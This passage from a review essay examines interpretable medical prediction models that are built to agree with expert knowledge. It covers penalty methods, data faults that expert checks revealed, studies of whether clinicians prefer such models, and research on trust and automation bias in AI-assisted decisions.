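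Wang suggests using fractional marks to express the experts' confidence, but these can give odd results in the EYE formula. If a model has only two features, which are identical but marked 1 and 0.8, the EYE penalty is smallest when the first has 48% of the weight and the second has 52%, so the feature the experts are less sure about gets slightly more. This happens because a lower mark increases the part of the penalty that depends on absolute weights but reduces the part that depends on squared weights. If the model also has 16 other known features, each with as much weight as these two combined, the split becomes about 89% to 11% in favour of the feature marked 1, so a mark of 0.8 has no fixed meaning as a level of confidence.

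Gennatas and colleagues have a more direct way to use disagreement among experts. Starting from their two rankings of the rules, by the clinicians' judgement and by the death rate, they penalise each rule's weight in proportion to

|difference between the two ranks| / standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings

Suppose each of two rules differs by 30 places between the two rankings. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first rule and 1 for the second, the penalties are 60 and 30. The method gives clinicians more influence when they agree with each other, which seems sensible, though a whole panel can agree and still be wrong.

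They also describe a softer version, which adds four times the largest standard deviation to the denominator. This prevents division by zero when the clinicians are unanimous, but nearly cancels the effect of disagreement. The extra penalty for a rule on which the clinicians agree completely is at most 25% higher than for the most divisive rule, if both are equally far from the data.

### Lists that go out of date

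The severity score that Wang and colleagues used to mark features in intensive care dates from 1984. A revised version from 1993 dropped blood glucose and added bilirubin, among other changes. In their experiment, a model therefore got credit for a large weight on glucose but none for bilirubin. The newer score would have reversed this without any change to the model.

Sometimes a field drops a belief altogether. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid until researchers in the 1980s found that a bacterium causes most of them. A list of known features written in 1980 would have left out the main cause.

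A risk factor may remain valid after medicine abandons a treatment that targets it. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. A large trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths. Extra heartbeats were still a sign of danger, and a model would have been right to use them. A feature recording whether a patient took the drugs is different, because its meaning changes once doctors stop prescribing them to most patients.

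### When the data and the experts conflict

A model may appear to conflict with expert knowledge only because two correlated features predict equally well. If a model uses the drip code where experts expected antibiotics, one can substitute antibiotics and test the new model on held-out patients. If its predictions are no worse, the drip code has no predictive advantage, and there is no reason to overrule the experts.

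If the predictions do get worse, the data contain something that the experts' feature doesn't explain, which could be a fault in the data or a gap in the experts' knowledge. Gennatas and colleagues show how to find out which. When the clinicians' ratings clashed with the death rates of patients with very low coma scores, the researchers suspected that breathing tubes had caused the low scores, and the team that maintains the database confirmed it. The data didn't record which patients had tubes, so the researchers got that information from a later release. The conflict disappeared once they looked at patients with and without tubes separately.

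If splitting the patients this way removes a conflict, that suggests a fault in the data or a missing variable. So does a pattern that changes when the same patients are recorded differently, as happened in the later release.

As with asthma, removing a suspicious column may not be enough. Gennatas and colleagues could use the other features to predict with 97% accuracy which patients had a breathing tube, so a model can use that information even without a column for it.

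Comparing important features would not have revealed one of the faults. The blood-oxygen ratio was the most important feature both in a model that predicted deaths and in a model that predicted the clinicians' answers. By a measure such as average precision, this is perfect agreement. But the clinicians were thinking about how well the lungs worked, while the model that predicted deaths was using the ratio to detect breathing tubes. The researchers found this conflict only because they had asked about groups of patients with specific ranges of the ratio, instead of asking which features mattered.

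If the pattern survives these checks, the experts may be wrong. Earlier medical research provided independent evidence that they were wrong about urea nitrogen and bilirubin. The clinicians also seemed to overestimate the risk for patients over 80, but this case is less clear. Doctors may send only the fitter patients of that age to intensive care, in which case the clinicians could be right about old people in general. Finding the same pattern at a second hospital wouldn't rule this out if doctors there select patients the same way. The asthma pattern could likewise appear wherever people with asthma get faster treatment. Ruling out such explanations would require comparing patients with similar conditions who received different care.

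Experts' lists can also be correct but incomplete. One model for diagnosing the cause of acute respiratory failure, which clinicians get right only about 70% of the time, used a narrow windpipe, called a sabre-sheath trachea, as a sign of chronic lung disease. According to Wang and colleagues, most clinicians would list signs such as overinflated lungs instead, yet the trachea sign was already in the medical literature. A field's knowledge therefore includes more than its experts will list on request, and a literature search should come before any claim that a model has discovered something or made a mistake.

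### Guarding against errors without losing discoveries

The case for agreement is that experts have information the hospital's records lack. They have seen patients elsewhere and know something about how the body works, so a coding fault at one hospital is unlikely to have misled them in the same way. They found the problem with the coma scores without seeing any death rates. Gennatas and colleagues point out that thousands of publications cite this database and that researchers had largely ignored the miscoding.

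A drawback of a list of known features is that it contains only what somebody has already found. The EYE penalty tends to remove features like the trachea, which probably goes together with overinflated lungs because both are signs of the same disease. If experts marked only the overinflation, EYE would shift weight to it from the trachea, and a doctor who read the finished model might never learn that the trachea was a useful sign. A simple precaution is to train the model with and without the experts' marks and see which features lose the most weight. Most will probably be stand-ins like the drip code, but some may be worth investigating.

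Sirocchi and colleagues propose measuring agreement only where the established view turned out to be correct. Their measure, relative accuracy, is the share of patients the protocol gets right that the model also gets right. Suppose a protocol is right about 600 of 1,000 patients. One model is right about 800 patients, including 520 of the 600, so its relative accuracy is 87%. Another is right about 790, including 590 of the 600, so its relative accuracy is 98%. A hospital might prefer the second model because it introduces only 10 errors that the protocol would have avoided, compared with 80 for the first. On diabetes data, a neural network trained to give extra weight to the patients the protocol gets right had a higher relative accuracy than an ordinary network, with similar overall performance. However, the measure doesn't count corrections of the protocol's mistakes, so a model that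 copied the protocol would score 100%.

Modelers usually use cross-validation to decide how much weight to give the experts overall. Gennatas and colleagues argue that it will discard the experts' knowledge if the validation patients come from the same source as the training patients and there are enough of them. Any fault in the records helps with prediction on those validation patients. With few cases, cross-validation can instead give the experts too much weight. Skinner and colleagues attribute LLM-Lasso's excessive reliance on poor scores to the random variation in cross-validation.

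Gennatas and colleagues recommend choosing the setting with data from a different institution. The rule in Wang and colleagues' work on shortcuts doesn't need such data, because it keeps the model as close to the experts' judgment as possible without a significant loss of accuracy. But the rule relies on the experts being trustworthy. If two features predict equally well and the experts mark the wrong one, such as the drip code instead of antibiotics, the rule can't detect the mistake.

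## Do experts prefer models whose reasons match what they know?

Experts say they prefer models whose reasons match what they know, but it is much less clear that they choose these models, use them or make better decisions with them. In small studies, neurologists and baseball fans gave higher ratings to models that met their expectations. But when six clinicians had to choose between pairs of prostate cancer models, slightly less than half of their choices were for the one that followed clinical knowledge. No published trial seems to have followed doctors using a credible linear model in practice.

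The assumption behind credibility dates back at least to the late 1990s, when Pazzani wrote in *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, a project summary, that experts are often reluctant to trust accurate models that don't use the tests they have grown to trust. Wang and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they give adoption as their first motive. But doctors may call a model acceptable in a survey and never use it on the ward, or they may use it and follow it even when it is wrong.

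### Ratings by neurologists and baseball fans

Pazzani and colleagues tested the assumption on their dementia rules. They drew 16 random samples of 200 patients and trained FOCL twice on each, once with the ban on conditions that go against experts' expectations and once without it. They gave the 32 resulting lists of rules in random order to two neurologists, who rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

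One neurologist had worked on the project for about a year, knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules, and gave the unrestricted lists an average rating of 3.25 and the restricted ones 5.56. The other neurologist had no connection with the project and didn't know its aims, so their ratings are better evidence. Those ratings averaged 0.25 for the unrestricted lists and 2.38 for the restricted ones.

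Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats the lists as the sample. The result suggests that these two neurologists would react the same way to more lists of this kind, but it can't show how other neurologists would.

An average of 2.38 out of 10 is also far from acceptance. A doctor might still hesitate over a rule list even when it is restricted. One such list in the paper ends with a rule that classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever their answers on the memory tests. The rule is consistent with the expected direction, but a retired professor who couldn't recall a word of the address would pass the screening.

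Strange conditions, counted as violations, mattered more to a list's rating than its length did. The correlation between rating and number of violations was, in absolute value, 0.43 for the neurologist on the project and 0.62 for the one outside it. The corresponding correlations between rating and number of conditions were 0.21 and 0.02. So these neurologists weren't simply favoring lists that were quick to read.

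In 2001, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle extended the work in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, adding a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. On average, experts were again more willing to use the rules learned with constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others.

Linear models have been tested more directly, though not with doctors. In *The Independent Sign Bias*, Pazzani and Bay (1999) fitted equations that predict baseball players' salaries from the previous season's statistics. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, gave negative weights to batting average, doubles and triples. Taken literally, these weights imply that a player would earn more by stopping at first base than by running on to second.

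They showed 15 equations to 47 students who knew baseball, and had them imagine being a player's agent. The students rated from −3 to +3 how willing they would be to use each equation as a rough estimate of a salary. The equations came from five methods:

- **Least squares** uses all eight features and lets the signs fall where they may.
- **Independent sign regression** also minimises the squared error, but each weight must have the sign it would have in a one-feature model (the requirement that uniLasso later adopted) or be zero.
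- **Mean coefficient regression** fits a one-feature model for each feature and averages them.
- **Stepwise regression** adds features one at a time for as long as each significantly improves the fit.
- **Independent sign stepwise regression** does the same, but rejects any feature that would produce a wrong sign.

In the table below, the features and wrong signs come from the equation fitted to all 270 players. The test error is the mean squared error on held-out players, scaled so that least squares is 100.

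| Method | Wrong signs | Features used | Test error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coefficient | 0 | 8 | 111 | 0.85 |
| Independent sign | 0 | 6 | 98 | 0.60 |
| Independent sign stepwise | 0 | 2 | 95 | −0.11 |
| Least squares | 3 | 8 | 100 | −0.82 |
| Stepwise | 1 | 3 | 96 | −1.09 |

Correcting the signs made the students significantly more willing to use the equations, both with and without stepwise selection (a difference of about 0.71 between two ratings was significant). This supports the assumption behind credibility, at least for people who know a subject well without being professionals.

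In the table, the students' favourite equations predicted worst, and the stepwise equations they disliked most were among the best predictors. On data about car mileage, the error of mean coefficient regression was nearly three times that of least squares. Pazzani and Bay suspect that people notice the sign of a weight and perhaps its rough size, but see no reason to think anyone could tell which of two similar equations fits better. A hospital that let its doctors pick the most sensible-looking model could therefore end up with an inaccurate one, which is a good reason to test performance separately, as Wang and colleagues do.

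The students also seem to have disliked equations that left out statistics they considered important. Both independent sign methods get every sign right, but the one with two features scored 0.72 lower than the one with six, a difference that only just reaches significance. This result fits Wang and colleagues' preference for dense weights on known features, but it casts some doubt on the belief that people accept a model more readily because it is short.

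### Choosing between two prostate cancer models

Experts' ratings of equations or rules don't show whether they would notice the same faults in a model they can't read directly. In the prostate cancer study, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, six clinicians with expertise in the disease compared boosted-tree models trained with and without the nine monotonicity constraints.

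The researchers trained 150 pairs of models on random sets of 400 patients, a size at which the constrained and unconstrained versions are about equally accurate. From the quarter of pairs whose explanations differed most, they picked nine at random, then chose 24 test patients for each pair. They divided these 216 patients among the clinicians, 36 to each.

For each patient, the clinician saw two SHAP bar charts side by side. Each chart showed the five features with the most influence on one model's prediction, their values, and how far each raised or lowered the predicted chance of survival. The clinicians had watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions about reading such charts, but nobody told them how the models differed. They chose the prediction they thought was better and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

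They chose the constrained model for 103 of the 216 patients (47.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with no preference or a slight one in either direction. Their confidence was practically the same whichever model they chose (2.62 for the constrained model and 2.65 for the other). These figures appear in an appendix.

The main text reports a different result. For each patient, the researchers added up the absolute differences between the two models' SHAP credits to measure how far apart the explanations were. In a logistic regression, each additional unit of distance raised the log odds of choosing the constrained model by 0.2947 (p = 0.031), which multiplies the odds by about 1.34. If a clinician had a 50% chance of choosing the constrained model for one patient, the chance would be 57% for another patient whose explanations were one unit further apart.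 The average distance was about 5.

The clinicians' choices weren't entirely random, since they chose the constrained model more often when the two models' explanations differed more. But they chose it slightly less than half the time overall, so if anything they leaned towards the unconstrained model when the explanations were more alike.

The trend is also fragile. It comes from a regression that adjusted for the pair of models but not for the clinician. Without any adjustment, the average distance was 5.42 when clinicians chose the constrained model and 4.88 when they didn't, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The regression's p-value was 0.031, but the experiment included only six people, so it is worth repeating with more.

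Vallon and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians can tell constrained models apart well enough for their choices to serve as training feedback, much as companies train chatbots on people's preferences between two answers. They regard the trend as first evidence that this is feasible, which is a narrower conclusion than that experts prefer constrained models.

The charts may have hidden the violations that clinicians care about. Seeing that predicted survival rises as the cancer's stage worsens requires comparing predictions at two stages. A chart for one patient shows only how much that patient's stage raised or lowered the prediction, which may look reasonable at either stage. In the dementia lists, by contrast, the neurologists could read the strange conditions directly. The prostate result may therefore have arisen more because clinicians couldn't see the violations than because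 they didn't care about them. Either way, it suggests that constraints alone won't persuade clinicians if the model remains hard to read.

### Trust and agreement

Interviews and surveys support the assumption more strongly. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, clinicians discussing self-adjusting brain implants were more likely to trust a model whose recommendations matched their clinical reasoning or "gut feeling". They thought detailed explanations of the algorithm did little to earn trust. HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* also wanted a tool to show that it agreed with clinical reasoning while they used it alongside their existing routine.

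The acute-care staff in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* put more emphasis on understanding. Among them, 79% agreed that knowing how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. An emergency physician said that even a black box "needs to at least make logical sense".

These are people's accounts of what would persuade them. They also don't separate agreement with a model's answers from agreement with its reasons. A doctor may trust a model because it reaches the same answer they do, and pay little attention to its reasons. The drip model from the imaginary hospital, for example, would usually agree with the specialist about who is at risk.

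*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured how much clinicians' reasons for a diagnosis overlapped with an AI system's. Clinicians marked the characteristics of a skin lesion that supported their diagnosis, and the system later gave its own diagnosis and characteristics. The researchers calculated overlap as twice the number of shared characteristics, divided by the number the clinician listed plus the number the system listed. If a clinician lists three characteristics and the system lists two, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

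The researchers then looked only at the 871 images where clinician and system had reached the same diagnosis. Trust rose with the overlap between their reasons, but the rank correlation was just 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.15), or less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. When the system gave a diagnosis without reasons, the correlation was not significant, as one would expect. Some clinicians may give high trust scores to everything, which would make a real effect look weaker. Still, the correlation would probably be larger if matching reasons were a major source of trust.

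A tool can also agree with experts because it was given their answers first. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians worked on diagnoses with an AI tool that gave its recommendations either before or after it was given their initial diagnoses. In a check of 29 cases of each kind, the tool's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the tool went first and 48% when it went second. Almost all the clinicians in both groups (96% and 97%) said that seeing the recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses.

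A credible model can also repeat what experts already believe, because their list guided its training. Its agreement with a like-minded doctor is stronger evidence when they share fewer errors. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right about 80% of yes-or-no cases, with both answers equally common. If their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 86%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 80%, so the model adds nothing to the doctor's own opinion.

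Professionals do seem to overlook the statistical dependence between a model's predictions and what they already know. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also ignored this dependence. Experts might trust a credible model more, which could correct the first error but make the second worse.

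### Whether agreement leads to better decisions

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The next table shows how many of the doctor's final decisions are correct, depending on how often the doctor switches to the model's answer.

| How often the doctor switches | Correct if the model is right in 60 cases | Correct if the model is right in 40 cases |
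|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong | 50 | 50 |
| 80% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong | 56 | 44 |
| 80% when the model is right, 50% when it is wrong | 68 | 62 |

If reasons that match what doctors know only make a model more persuasive, they help when the model is more accurate than the doctor and do harm otherwise. To help in both cases, they have to make doctors switch to the model's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

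*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily make them better at telling right advice from wrong. It also cites dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased lay people's automation bias (the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong), while experienced physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice. If this holds more widely, the people best able to judge whether a model's reasons match medical knowledge are also the least likely to be misled.

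People's confidence is a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped them. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. They had learned beforehand that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so copying its answers would probably have made them more accurate.

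The form of an explanation also affects how often it misleads people. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people were wrong to switch to the AI's suggestion. Text explanations misled participants without AI experience 73.3% of the time. Participants with experience were misled most often by bar charts, at 59.0%, compared with 36.9% for text. Two tests of the same credible model could therefore have different results because one showed its weights in a chart and the other described them in text.

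Bad advice can mislead clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied 259 clinicians with and without AI predictions. With the predictions, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points among the 181 who had never used a clinical decision tool and by 9 points among the 78 who had. Withholding some of the predictions restored all of the lost accuracy for those who had used such a tool but only 3 points for the others, who also missed far more positive cases than they did when working alone.

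The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians who trust AI tend to accept its recommendations, and that wrong recommendations lower their performance. If trust is high and the advice is wrong often enough, they can do worse than without AI. Anything that raises trust, including credibility, makes the model's remaining errors more harmful.

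The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust was in line with the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Alignment with clinical reasoning influenced this, as did relevant explanations, signals of certainty and feedback on performance. One of the 11 studies deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations and found that explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

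The review of trust research in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports similarly mixed findings. Explanations can increase trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant, and can reduce it when they are confusing or take too much effort. The review also mentions the risk of confirmation bias. For example, a doctor who already suspects an infection may see antibiotics at the top of the model's list and stop looking for other causes.

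None of these experiments compares two equally accurate models, one whose reasons experts accept and one whose reasons they reject, which is the comparison needed to support the case for credibility. Measuring trust alone wouldn't be enough, but *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. For *C. difficile*, researchers could randomly assign doctors to the EYE model or the lasso model, which are about equally accurate, and record how often doctors consult their assigned model, when they overrule it and what happens to the patients.

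Such a trial would need to include cases where the model is wrong for reasons that seem plausible, as happened when the blood-oxygen ratio served as a proxy for breathing tubes.
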